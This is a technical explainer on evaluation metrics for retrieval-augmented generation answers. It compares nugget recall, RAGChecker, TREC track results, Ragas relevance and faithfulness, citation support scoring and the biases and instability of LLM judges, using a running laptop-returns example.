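| Answer | 14-day limit | 15 percent fee | Strict vital recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | Supported | Supported | 2/2 |
| B (wrong deadline) | Not supported | Supported | 1/2 |
| C (no fee) | Supported | Not supported | 1/2 |
| D (unsupported addition) | Supported | Supported | 2/2 |

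Answer A now gets full marks, without anyone having to list "two weeks" as an alias of "14 days". Answer D also gets full marks, which is right for completeness because its sentence about refunds doesn't remove any required information.

But B, which gives a false deadline, scores the same as C, which is true but leaves out the fee. Nugget recall counts the facts that are present, so a false statement lowers the score no more than an omission does. An answer with two wrong figures would score 0, the same as "I don't know".

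More lenient scoring can make this worse. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) also reports a version that gives half a point for partial support. If the judge labelled "within 30 days" as partial support for the deadline nugget, B would score 0.75 and the false answer would score higher than the incomplete one.

Some evaluators penalise errors directly. *CRAG* (2024), a set of test questions for RAG systems, scores each answer as a whole: 1 if it is perfect, 0.5 if it has only minor errors, 0 if the system declines to answer, and −1 if it is wrong. *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) has a judge grade accuracy and completeness separately, and passes an answer only if its accuracy is strong and its completeness is at least adequate.

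### RAGChecker's recall and claim recall

RAGChecker, a toolkit from Amazon, keeps errors and omissions apart by splitting both texts. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, use a language model to break the reference and the system's answer into short claims. A second step checks which claims in each text follow from the other. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that follow from the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that follow from the answer. F1 combines them as it does for word overlap. With accurate claim extraction and checking, the laptop answers would get these scores:

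| Answer | Claims in answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| B (wrong deadline) | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| C (no fee) | 1 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| D (unsupported addition) | 3 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |

Counting claims instead of words moves A from last place to first and B from first to last. Recall still can't distinguish B from C, but precision can, because B makes a claim that the reference contradicts and C doesn't. However, precision doesn't measure only errors, since D would lose the same amount even if its sentence about refunds were true.

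The names "recall" and "claim recall" are easy to confuse. Recall measures how complete the answer is. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025), for example, uses it as its completeness score. Claim recall, as Ru and colleagues use the term, measures retrieval, as the share of the reference's claims that the retrieved passages contain. Context utilization is the share of those retrieved claims that the answer uses.

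Let $G$ be the set of claims in the reference, $R$ the ones that the passages contain, and $M$ the ones that the answer contains. Then

$$\text{claim recall} = \frac{|R|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{context utilization} = \frac{|R \cap M|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M|}{|G|}$$

If the model adds nothing correct from memory, the answer's recall is claim recall multiplied by context utilization. Comparing these two factors helps a developer find the cause of an omission. With the original passage, which contains both the deadline and the fee, Answer C has a claim recall of 2/2 and a context utilization of 1/2, because the model left out a fact it had been given. If the search had missed the fee, claim recall would be 1/2 and context utilization 1/1. The answer's recall is 1/2 in both cases, but the developer would need to improve the prompt or model in the first case and the search in the second.

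Ru and colleagues report that their metrics matched people's preferences between answers better than earlier metrics did. For nugget scores, TREC provides a larger comparison with human work.

### TREC 2024: reliable for systems, unreliable for answers

Teams in the TREC 2024 competition submitted answers of up to 400 words to questions from Bing's search logs. NIST's assessors marked 45 runs (a run is one system's full set of answers) on 56 questions, by hand, against a list of nuggets for each question. For 36 questions, the assessors edited a list that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours per question.

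Pradeep and colleagues compared these results with AutoNuggetizer's. On the 36 questions with edited lists, the fully automatic scores and the human ones ranked the 45 runs in nearly the same order, with a tau of 0.887. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 94 percent of pairs of runs. But when the researchers ranked the runs on each question separately, the average tau was only 0.490, which corresponds to agreement on about 75 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

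The size of the lists helps explain the gap. An edited list had 14 nuggets on average, about nine of them vital. If the judge wrongly marks one vital nugget, that answer's score changes by about 0.12, which could move it past many other answers, but the run's average over 36 questions changes by only 0.003. As with METEOR's scores for translations, averaging hides errors that are obvious in a single text.

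One answer from the competition shows how large the error can be. A system built on GPT-4o answered the question "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". The automatic process found four of its nine vital nuggets in the answer, for a score of 0.44. The human assessor, using the edited list, found one of six, for a score of 0.17. Both lists included the nugget that African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. GPT-4o marked it as supported and the assessor as not supported. Either verdict is defensible, because the answer described rulers "transporting them to the coast" but didn't mention forts.

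Pradeep and colleagues therefore call their framework "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". A developer can use it with a few dozen questions to choose between two systems if the difference between them is not tiny, but a low score on one answer is only a reason to read that answer.

Agreement improved when people edited the list of nuggets and only the marking was automated, with the average tau within a question rising from 0.490 to 0.662. This division of labour makes sense because people need to prepare the list only once, but the marking must be repeated for every new version of a system. It would suit the laptop shop well, since writing down two facts per question takes only a minute.

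The 0.887 figure is probably somewhat too high. The assessors started from GPT-4o's drafts, so their lists may have stayed close to what the automatic process would produce. On the 20 questions for which they wrote the lists from scratch, the tau across runs was 0.727. Some of this drop comes from averaging over fewer questions, because the tau on a 20-question subset of the edited lists was also lower, at 0.826. The rest may come from the influence of the drafts or from differences between the questions.

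### TREC 2025: longer questions and a second measure

The 2025 competition replaced short search queries with narratives, which are multi-part requests of two or three sentences. One was about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, four models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each drafted a list of nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merged the lists and removed duplicates. Using several models should make the list depend less on any one model's judgment of what is important.

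The organisers also broke each narrative into sub-narratives, such as "athlete compensation issues" and "inclusion in sports". GPT-4.1 drafted the sub-narratives and people checked them. Each nugget belongs to one sub-narrative, and an answer covers a sub-narrative if it fully supports at least one of that sub-narrative's nuggets.

Sub-narrative coverage gives a second measure of completeness, which is much easier to satisfy than strict vital recall. The run that scored best under human marking covered 70 percent of the sub-narratives but only 39 percent of the vital nuggets. It said something about most parts of the request but left out most of the facts that the assessors considered essential. Sub-narrative coverage is close to the question standard of completeness, though it also requires the reply to contain a listed fact, while strict vital recall follows the nugget standard.

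Assessors marked 20 runs on 22 narratives by hand, and the published scores can be compared with the automatic ones. When GPT-4.1 did only the marking, using nuggets edited by people, it put 171 of the 190 pairs of runs in the same order as the assessors did, for a tau (corrected for ties) of about 0.84. When models also wrote the nuggets, from documents that people had judged relevant, tau was about 0.78. The overview found the weakest agreement when models judged the documents as well. The pattern was less consistent for sub-narrative coverage, where automating the marking changed the order of the runs more than automating the nuggets did.

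The ranking of the runs was more consistent than their scores. With identical nuggets, all 20 runs scored higher when GPT-4.1 did the marking, with one rising from 0.37 to 0.50 and another from 0.30 to 0.46. In 2024 the difference went the other way. GPT-4o marked 27 percent of the edited nuggets as fully supported, compared with the assessors' 36 percent, because it used "partly supported" much more often. The quality that a strict vital recall of 0.5 represents therefore depends on the judge, so a team that switches judges should rescore its old answers before comparing them with new ones.

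### Who decides what is vital

Strict vital recall excludes okay nuggets, so which nuggets are labelled vital can matter as much as the marking. In 2024, GPT-4o labelled 72.5 percent of its nuggets vital across all 301 questions, while the assessors labelled about 60 percent vital on the questions they worked on.

GPT-4o and the assessor also chose different nuggets as vital. For the question about African rulers, GPT-4o labelled the nugget that rulers waged wars to capture slaves as vital, while the assessor labelled it as okay. The assessor considered the transport of captives to coastal forts vital, but GPT-4o labelled it as okay in the list it had made from the same documents. The assessor also labelled the goods that rulers received in exchange as okay, although the answer covered them well. If the assessor had labelled the nugget about firearms as vital, the answer's score would have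 risen from 1/6 to 2/7.

The prompt for extracting nuggets includes the line "Prefer nuggets that provide more interesting information", which may lead GPT-4o to choose interesting facts over ones the reader needs. For example, a customer returning an item needs to know about a 15 percent restocking fee, even if the fee isn't interesting.

Asking several people can make the choice less arbitrary. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a 2006 method that weights each nugget by how many assessors consider it important. A shop could ask a few of its support staff to judge the nuggets, since they know which omissions lead to complaints.

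Metrics that take their facts from a reference answer have the same problem, though it is less visible. RAGChecker gives every claim in the reference equal weight, so a reference with many minor details makes a short, adequate answer look incomplete. Ru and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short reference answers into long ones for six of the ten subject areas in their test, so recall in those areas partly measures whether a system chose the same details as GPT-4. *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition whose organisers reduced this problem by having a model sort the reference's claims and counting only those that answered the question directly or were useful.

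The score ignores true facts that are missing from the list, so it can underrate an answer that includes them or overrate one that omits them. If refunds do take three working days and customers want to know this, Answer D is more helpful than A, but both get 2/2. If the shop requires the charger back but the list leaves this out, an answer that omits it also gets 2/2, and the customer makes a wasted trip. A list can contain only what was in the judged documents, and AutoNuggetizer's can contain at most 20 items. Lists also go out of date when the documents change. A developer can guard against these gaps by reading a sample of answers with perfect scores and looking for useful facts that the list lacks or important ones that the answers omit. Lists are also less useful if a system has been built around the grader's nuggets, a danger that *Insider Knowledge* (2026) examines.

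### Why longer answers tend to score higher

As with token recall, adding a fact to an answer can raise nugget recall but can't lower it, as long as the judge marks accurately. In the early results from TREC 2024, based on 21 questions, longer answers tended to score higher. The six best runs by human marking averaged between 288 and 328 words per answer, while the median run averaged about 180.

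Length alone did not guarantee a high score, since one run averaged 373 words and scored only 0.40, while another averaged 152 words and scored 0.53. Repetition doesn't help either, because each nugget counts only once. A longer answer scores higher only if it includes more of the listed facts. Those additional facts may be what the reader wants, or the system may be including everything it found on the chance that some of it is on the list. Better systems might also tend to write more. The correlation can't separate these explanations.

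An answer that pasted in the shop's entire returns policy would score 2/2, and would also do well on token recall. A length limit prevents the worst cases. TREC allowed 400 words, and the LiveRAG organisers scored only the first 300 words of each answer. Evaluators can also limit comparisons to systems that write answers of similar length. Pradeep and colleagues suggest this when they ask what the best possible score is for a given number of words.

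A length limit doesn't discourage padding below it, so some evaluators add a score that padding can lower. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a related competition for writing reports, takes the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and the share of sentences that their citations support. This combined score penalizes invented sentences but not true, well-cited sentences that are irrelevant to the question, so evaluators need to judge relevance separately to catch those.

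## Relevance and faithfulness as judged by a language model

A language model can grade both relevance and faithfulness without a reference answer. *Ragas* (Es, James et al., 2023) proposed the best-known procedures for both, and the toolkit of the same name still builds on them.

### Guessing the question from the answer

Es and colleagues call an answer relevant if it addresses the question directly. By their definition, false statements don't lower relevance, but omissions and redundant details do. They measure it by working backwards:

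1. A language model reads the answer without the question and writes a question that the answer would fit. It does this $n$ times.
2. An embedding model turns the real question and the generated ones into vectors.
3. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question and the generated ones.

If $q$ is the real question, $q_i$ is a generated one and $E$ is the embedding model, then

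$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(E(q),\, E(q_i)\big)$$

Ragas' answer relevancy metric is based on the idea that a model should be able to reconstruct the question from a good answer. *Answer Relevancy*, the toolkit's guide to the metric, uses the example of a question that asks where France is and what its capital is. Given the answer "France is in western Europe", a model would generate only questions about location, which are less similar to the original.

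For the laptop question, a model might write these:

| Text | Generated question |
|---|---|
| Reference | "How long do customers have to return an opened laptop, and what is the fee?" |
| A (correct paraphrase) | "How long do I have to send it back, and how much of the price do you keep?" |
| B (wrong deadline) | "How long do customers have to return an opened laptop, and what is the fee?" |
| C (no fee) | "How long do customers have to return an opened laptop?" |
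| D (unsupported addition) | "What are the deadline, fee and refund time for returning an opened laptop?" |

The model generates the same question from answer B as from the reference, so both get the same score. Even if the model had included "30 days" in its question, the customer's question contains no figure to conflict with it. Answer A could score lower than B because it never mentions a laptop. C and D should both lose points, as Es and colleagues intended, but how many depends on the embedding model.

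The current toolkit generates three questions by default. In its guide, "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.917 as an answer to a question about when the first Super Bowl was held. Even an answer that gives exactly what the user asked for can therefore score below 1. Scores usually fall between 0 and 1 but can be negative, because cosines can be. *ragR* (2026), an R package for evaluation, converts the scores to a three-point scale before comparing them with human ratings.

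Newer versions of the procedure also check for evasive answers. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* describes a reimplementation of the toolkit's logic in which, each time the model writes a question, it also labels the answer as committal or noncommittal. If every label is "noncommittal", the score is 0.

### Asking for a grade directly

A simpler method is to give the judge the question and the answer and ask how well the answer addresses the question. *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) does this with Meta's open model Llama 70B, which scores each answer from 0 to 100. The question makes clear that "it" in Answer A means the laptop, so A should score as well as the reference. C should lose marks for leaving out the cost. B should still get full marks, because the judge has nothing to check B's deadline against.

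Relevance is one of five CCRS scores. The judge also grades how well the answer fits the passages and how well it balances brevity with detail, both without a reference answer. The other two scores, correctness and recall, require a reference answer. An exact match with the reference makes up 70 percent of the correctness score and the judge's grade makes up 30 percent, so a correct paraphrase such as Answer A can't score above 0.30 for correctness.

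Muhamed tested CCRS on six RAG systems using 4,719 biomedical questions and found that its relevance score was highly effective at telling the systems apart. This is useful, but a score that clearly separates systems can still rank them differently from how people would.

Direct grading of relevance did badly in an early comparison by Es and colleagues. ChatGPT wrote questions about 50 recent Wikipedia pages and answered each one twice, once normally and once under an instruction to be incomplete. Two people chose the more relevant answer in each pair. The question-guessing procedure matched their choice 78 percent of the time. Direct grades from 0 to 10 matched it 52 percent of the time, about what chance would give, partly because the researchers broke ties at random.

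The judge was a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about direct grading by current models. The test also covered only incomplete answers, not off-topic ones. *ARES* (2023) soon outperformed Ragas by using judges trained for each quality, and its accuracy on answer relevance was 14.4 percentage points higher on average.

### Supported claims divided by all claims

To measure faithfulness, Es and colleagues first have the judge break the answer into short statements. The judge sees the question at this stage, which helps it work out what words such as "it" refer to. It then reads the retrieved passages and decides whether each statement follows from them, with a brief explanation before each verdict. The score is

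$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported statements}}{\text{number of statements}}$$

An accurate judge would score the laptop answers like this:

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | Two-week limit, 15 percent fee | None | 2/2 |
| B (wrong deadline) | 15 percent fee | 30-day limit | 1/2 |
| C (no fee) | 14-day limit | None | 1/1 |
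| D (unsupported addition) | 14-day limit, 15 percent fee | Refunds in three working days | 2/3 |

Answer A, which had the lowest K-Precision of the four, gets full marks here because the judge compares meanings. Answer B loses half its score even though "30 days" appears in the passage, because the judge detects that the figure applies to unopened laptops.

The instructions call for one or more statements from each sentence, so the score depends on how the judge splits the answer. Answer B would score 0/1 if the judge kept it as a single statement, and 2/3 if the judge made "opened laptops can be returned" a separate statement. Ragas' *Faithfulness* splits a sentence about Einstein's birth into a correct country and a wrong date, for a score of 0.5, but a different split would change that score too.

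The same guide offers a cheaper option that checks the statements with a small classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open. A language model still splits the answer into statements, so this doesn't solve the problem.

Padding an answer with supported statements can raise its score. If Answer B also said that unopened laptops can be returned within 30 days at no charge, it would gain two supported statements and its score would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, but it would still give the customer the wrong deadline.

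Longer answers don't always score higher, though. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had a model answer 50 questions with three different prompts, using the same passages each time. Faithfulness averaged 0.82 for one-sentence answers, 0.86 for answers with no length instruction, and 0.64 for detailed answers.

Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the judge marks as supported, so extra claims lower it only if they are supported less often than the others. Levy and colleagues' suggestion that short answers score better because they contain fewer claims to check is therefore incomplete. The detailed answers scored higher after a statistical adjustment for length, although the unadjusted score still describes the answers users would read. In a separate test, a prompt that asked for a citation for each claim also produced longer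 answers but raised faithfulness from 0.61 to 0.77, so what the model adds matters more than length alone.

### Why a faithful answer can still be a bad one

Answer C gets a perfect score because faithfulness, like K-Precision, doesn't penalize omissions. A perfect score also doesn't show that an answer is true, since the passage may be outdated or about the wrong product. If the model used its own knowledge to correct an outdated deadline, its answer would score lower.

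Levy and colleagues point out that faithfulness can rise if the passages and answers both become vaguer, since a vague claim is easier to support. For example, almost any returns policy supports the claim "Returns are possible for a limited time." A developer who sees faithfulness improve should therefore check whether the answers have become less specific.

One system can also score higher than another on relevance but lower on faithfulness. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) compared two models on technical support cases at Dell. The table shows the models' Ragas-style scores.

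| Model | Faithfulness, short queries | Relevance, short queries | Faithfulness, long queries | Relevance, long queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Llama leads on faithfulness and gpt-oss on relevance, for both kinds of query. Averaging the two scores would put Llama ahead, but only because it weights them equally, which may not suit a support desk.

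Chhabra and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade directly how well the evidence supported each reply. On long queries, gpt-oss scored higher by this measure, 0.76 to 0.71, though it had scored lower on the Ragas-style metric. Two scores for roughly the same quality may therefore not be interchangeable. Two human experts checked GPT-4's hallucination verdicts on 60 replies, and the verdicts matched theirs 88 percent of the time. This gives some support to the direct grades, but the sample is small.

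### How faithfulness scores compare with human grades

Es and colleagues tested faithfulness on the same 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page's introduction and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. Ragas scores matched their choices 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for direct grades and 54 percent for a prompt that asked ChatGPT to choose between the answers.

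This test was easy because the pages covered events after the model's training data ended, so a model without the page often had to guess. A judge that can spot those guesses may still miss one wrong number in an answer that otherwise follows its source.

Levy and colleagues ran a more demanding test with version 0.4 of the toolkit and GPT-5.1 as the judge. Two people with experience of RAG evaluation graded 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

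| Measure | Between the two people | First person and Ragas | Second person and Ragas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Ragas scored 54 percent of the answers within 0.1 of the first person's score, while the two people were that close on 80 percent. The lower tau suggests that the metric is better at separating good answers from bad ones than at ordering answers of similar quality. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that 50 answers are too few to confirm the metric's rankings of their many system configurations.

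### Citation support at TREC

Ragas compares each claim with everything the system retrieved. The TREC competitions instead check whether a cited document supports the sentence that cites it, which is closer to what a reader can verify. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a grader gives each sentence paired with a document it cites 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

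Weighted precision is the total number of points divided by the number of citations judged. Weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences in the answer. A three-sentence answer about the laptop, with two citations to the shop's returns passage, might score as follows:

| Sentence | Citation | Support | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Opened laptops can be returned within 14 days, and refunds take three working days." | Returns passage | Partial | 0.5 |
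| "A restocking fee of 15 percent applies." | Returns passage | Full | 1 |
| "Most customers receive an email confirmation." | None | None | 0 |

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.50$$

An uncited sentence lowers citation recall but leaves citation precision unchanged. A system could therefore keep its precision high by citing sources only for the sentences most likely to be supported, which is why TREC reports both. Recall can also understate how well an answer is supported, because a sentence without a citation counts as unsupported even if a retrieved passage contains the fact.

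To save time, TREC's graders checked each sentence against only the first document it cited. A sentence that took a return deadline from one document and a fee from another would get only partial credit, even if it cited both.

In 2024, NIST assessors and GPT-4o graded 45 runs on 36 questions. On 22 of the questions, the assessors did not see GPT-4o's labels, and they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56 percent of 6,742 pairs. Given how often each used the three labels, about 34 percent agreement would be expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72 percent, for a kappa of about 0.57. Some of that increase may come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o's label.

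GPT-4o graded more leniently than the assessors. In the 22-question set, it found no support in 18 percent of pairs, compared with 35 percent for the assessors, and it used "partial support" more often. Averaging over many answers again hid much of the disagreement. Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's ranking of runs and the assessors' ranking was above 0.79.

When GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed, the assessors weren't always right. Thakur and colleagues had another person regrade 537 disagreements. For those from the 22-question set, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original assessor 31 percent. Assessors sometimes missed a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage, or accepted a claim that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o sometimes confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists,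 or overlooked the end of a sentence. One extra grader can't settle who was right overall, but the 56 percent figure clearly reflects human mistakes as well as GPT-4o's.

The 2025 competition used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, as the automatic grader. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports that the model ranked the runs much as people did on 17 narratives, but gave nearly every run a higher score, by uneven amounts. People gave two runs weighted precisions of 0.49 and 0.75, while GPT-OSS gave them 0.80 and 0.79. An automatic grader can therefore seriously misjudge the difference between two runs even when its scores correlate highly with people's across all runs.

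In the same competition, a developer who chose a system by support alone would have picked one that left out nearly everything the assessors considered essential. The run that people judged best on support had a weighted recall of 0.84 for support, but it covered only 6 percent of the vital nuggets, the lowest share among the 20 runs that assessors marked for completeness. The run that covered the most vital nuggets, 39 percent, had a weighted recall of 0.36 for support.

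### "I don't know", partial answers and false premises

A relevance judge that reads only the question and the reply can't distinguish a correct refusal, given when the passages lack the answer, from a failure to use passages that contain it. GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* reproduces a Ragas-style prompt that lists "I don't know" as an example of a noncommittal answer. Under the rule NomaDamas describes, an honest refusal would score 0, while Answer B, with its false deadline, could score above 0.9, so tuning a system for this metric would train it to guess.

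Faithfulness has the opposite problem. "I don't know" makes no claim about the shop's policy, so the formula becomes 0/0 and the evaluator has to choose a value. Counting refusals as 1 rewards a system that never answers, while counting them as 0 penalizes one that correctly refuses when its search has failed. It is better to leave refusals out of the faithfulness average and report the refusal rate separately for questions that the passages can and can't answer. This requires first sorting a sample of questions into those two groups.

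A rubric also needs a rule for partial answers. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from a company that makes evaluation tools, counts answering half of a two-part question as a failure of relevance, along with deflecting the question. Answer C fails by that standard, and so does "You have 14 days, but I couldn't find the fee", although this reply is more useful because the customer then knows to ask about the cost. A rubric can give credit for such an admission if the judge is also given the passages and can confirm that the fee isn't in them.

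Questions with a false premise can make both relevance and faithfulness scores misleading. Suppose a customer asks, "What is the restocking fee if I return an opened laptop after 60 days?" The right reply is that the shop doesn't accept opened laptops after 14 days. "The restocking fee is 15 percent" accepts the false premise, but a question generated from it would be about restocking fees, so it may score higher for relevance than the right reply. It also gets a perfect faithfulness score, because the retrieved passage gives a fee of 15 percent.

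The evaluator can tell the judge to treat a correction of the premise as a relevant answer and to check what a reply implies as well as what it states. Chhabra and colleagues include a score for whether the reply is the right type, such as a diagnosis, an instruction or a request for clarification. A similar score could cover corrections and refusals, as long as the judge has enough evidence to decide which type is right.

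### Facts that the search missed

Suppose again that the shop requires the charger back, but the search finds only the passage with the deadline and the fee. Answer A then gets full marks for faithfulness and should get full marks from a direct judge of relevance.

A judge can detect some gaps without a reference. If the passages didn't mention cost, the second half of the customer's question would have no answer. But the customer didn't ask about a charger, and nothing in the retrieved passage suggests a rule about one, so the judge has little to indicate that the rule is missing.

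Es and colleagues measure context relevance as the share of sentences in the retrieved passages that the judge considers useful for answering the question. This penalises a search that returns irrelevant text, but it doesn't detect missing information. A search that returned one useful sentence and nothing else would get a perfect score, even if it missed five other useful sentences.

Chhabra and colleagues come closer with a context sufficiency score, meant to measure whether the passages contain all the evidence a reply needs. The judge has no access to the rest of the collection, so it has to infer what might be missing. Their results suggest that this inference is unreliable. On long queries, the sufficiency score was 0.74 for gpt-oss and 0.65 for Llama, even though both models used identical retrieval pipelines and conversation histories. The judge graded the passages and the reply in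 a single call, so a better reply may have made the same evidence look more complete.

Detecting a missing fact reliably requires information beyond the question, the answer and the retrieved passages. The context recall score in *ragR*, for example, checks whether the passages contain enough to support a reference answer. The judge can still fail when it has a reference answer. Levy and colleagues excluded the Ragas version of context recall from their analysis because GPT-5.1 gave systematically unreliable results. For live questions with no reference answer, the shop would need someone who knows its returns policy to check a sample of answers against the full set of documents.

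## Errors that come from the judge itself

An LLM judge can change its verdict on the same answer when someone rewords the prompt, repeats the test or switches to a newer model. Token recall can also be badly wrong about an answer, but its error is the same every time. The length, layout and order of the answers can also affect an LLM judge's verdict. Researchers have measured some of these effects on RAG answers and others only on essays, chatbot replies or research proposals, where their size may be different.

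### Rewording the prompt

A judge's verdict depends on everything in the prompt, including the wording of the instructions. Rewording the instructions slightly changes the probability of each verdict, which can change the result when two verdicts are almost equally likely.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this in *JudgeSense* with 25 judges and 880 items that people had already labelled. In one pair of instructions, they asked whether a statement was "factually correct" in the first and "accurate" in the second. Each judge received both instructions twice. They took the share of items on which a judge gave the same verdict when the instruction was repeated, and subtracted the share on which it gave the same verdict across the two wordings. The difference is the effect of rewording, with ordinary run-to-run variation removed.

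| Task | Average cost of rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 |

A five-point scale has more boundaries at which a verdict can change, but that doesn't fully explain why coherence lost the most points, because it still did when the researchers reduced its scale to two labels. The loss also varied widely between judges. On coherence, Llama 4 Scout lost 33 points after rewording and Mistral Medium lost 9. Nobody independently checked that each pair of instructions calls for the same judgement, so part of the loss may reflect real differences in meaning.

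*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a smaller test with two judges and ten questions. On several questions, rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict over 20 runs. The new wording also made verdicts less consistent, particularly on questions that were already borderline.

### Repeating the same test

Developers usually try to make a judge's verdicts repeatable by fixing the model version and setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and at zero it should always choose the most probable one. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each with these settings on standard chatbot tests. On one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13 percent of its verdicts between runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5 and 10 percent.

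The likely cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A cloud service processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

Flipped verdicts often cancel out in the total. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun altered 21.2 percent of individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only about a point. Gemini's sets of top-ranked models were identical in all ten of Ayyagari's runs, but the two Claude Sonnet judges' top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

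The winner of a close comparison between RAG systems can also change from run to run. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran five trials on the same questions, comparing ordinary RAG with FastGraphRAG, a GraphRAG system that searches a network of linked facts. Each system won twice, and one trial was a tie. In their full procedure, each trial also generates new answers, so some of this variation may come from the systems and not the judge.

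### Changing the judge model

A newer version of a judge model can be more lenient than the old one, although developers often assume it will be stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma became stricter on a specially constructed set of proposals, but its shift on a broader set was too small to be sure of.

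Mistral's update was much worse. The new version gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the selections for the top 30 percent changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a developer who read only the explanations might not have noticed. The fault didn't appear when the same model reviewed code, so a judge can pass a check on one task and fail on another.

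Updates can also change how well a judge agrees with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and fell by more when 4.6 replaced 4.5. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of another model, MiniMax. The only single step that reliably improved accuracy was from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size up.

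A different judge can erase one system's lead over another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests how models answer when the supplied text covers only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own answers 0.10 higher than another model's, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.02 lower than the other model's, a gap too small to rank the two. The paper attributes the change mainly to Haiku's general leniency rather than self-preference, because Sonnet found many more unsupported claims in both models' answers. The test had only 30 cases, and the original lead was barely distinguishable from chance.

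In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Claude Opus 4.7 regraded answers that Ragas, using GPT-5.1 as judge, had scored for faithfulness. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.44. Opus graded each answer directly on a five-step scale, whereas Ragas counts supported claims, so the difference in method may explain some of the disagreement.

### Length, formatting and confident wording

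Length is sometimes a sign of quality, because a complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one. People often choose longer answers, and did so about 70 percent of the time in the human votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. A model trained on such choices may learn to reward length even when the extra words add nothing.

To measure how length affects the judging of RAG answers, Zeng and colleagues ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and had a judge compare the two sets of answers, cancelling out the effect of answer order. The answers averaged about 200 tokens, and a difference of 25 tokens could produce a gap of more than 50 percentage points between the longer and shorter answers' win rates. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human choices between long answers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 also tended to pick the longer answer when they disagreed with people.

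Not every judge has this bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The length column below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The formatting column is the share for text with headings and bullet points minus the share for plain prose with the same content.

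| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

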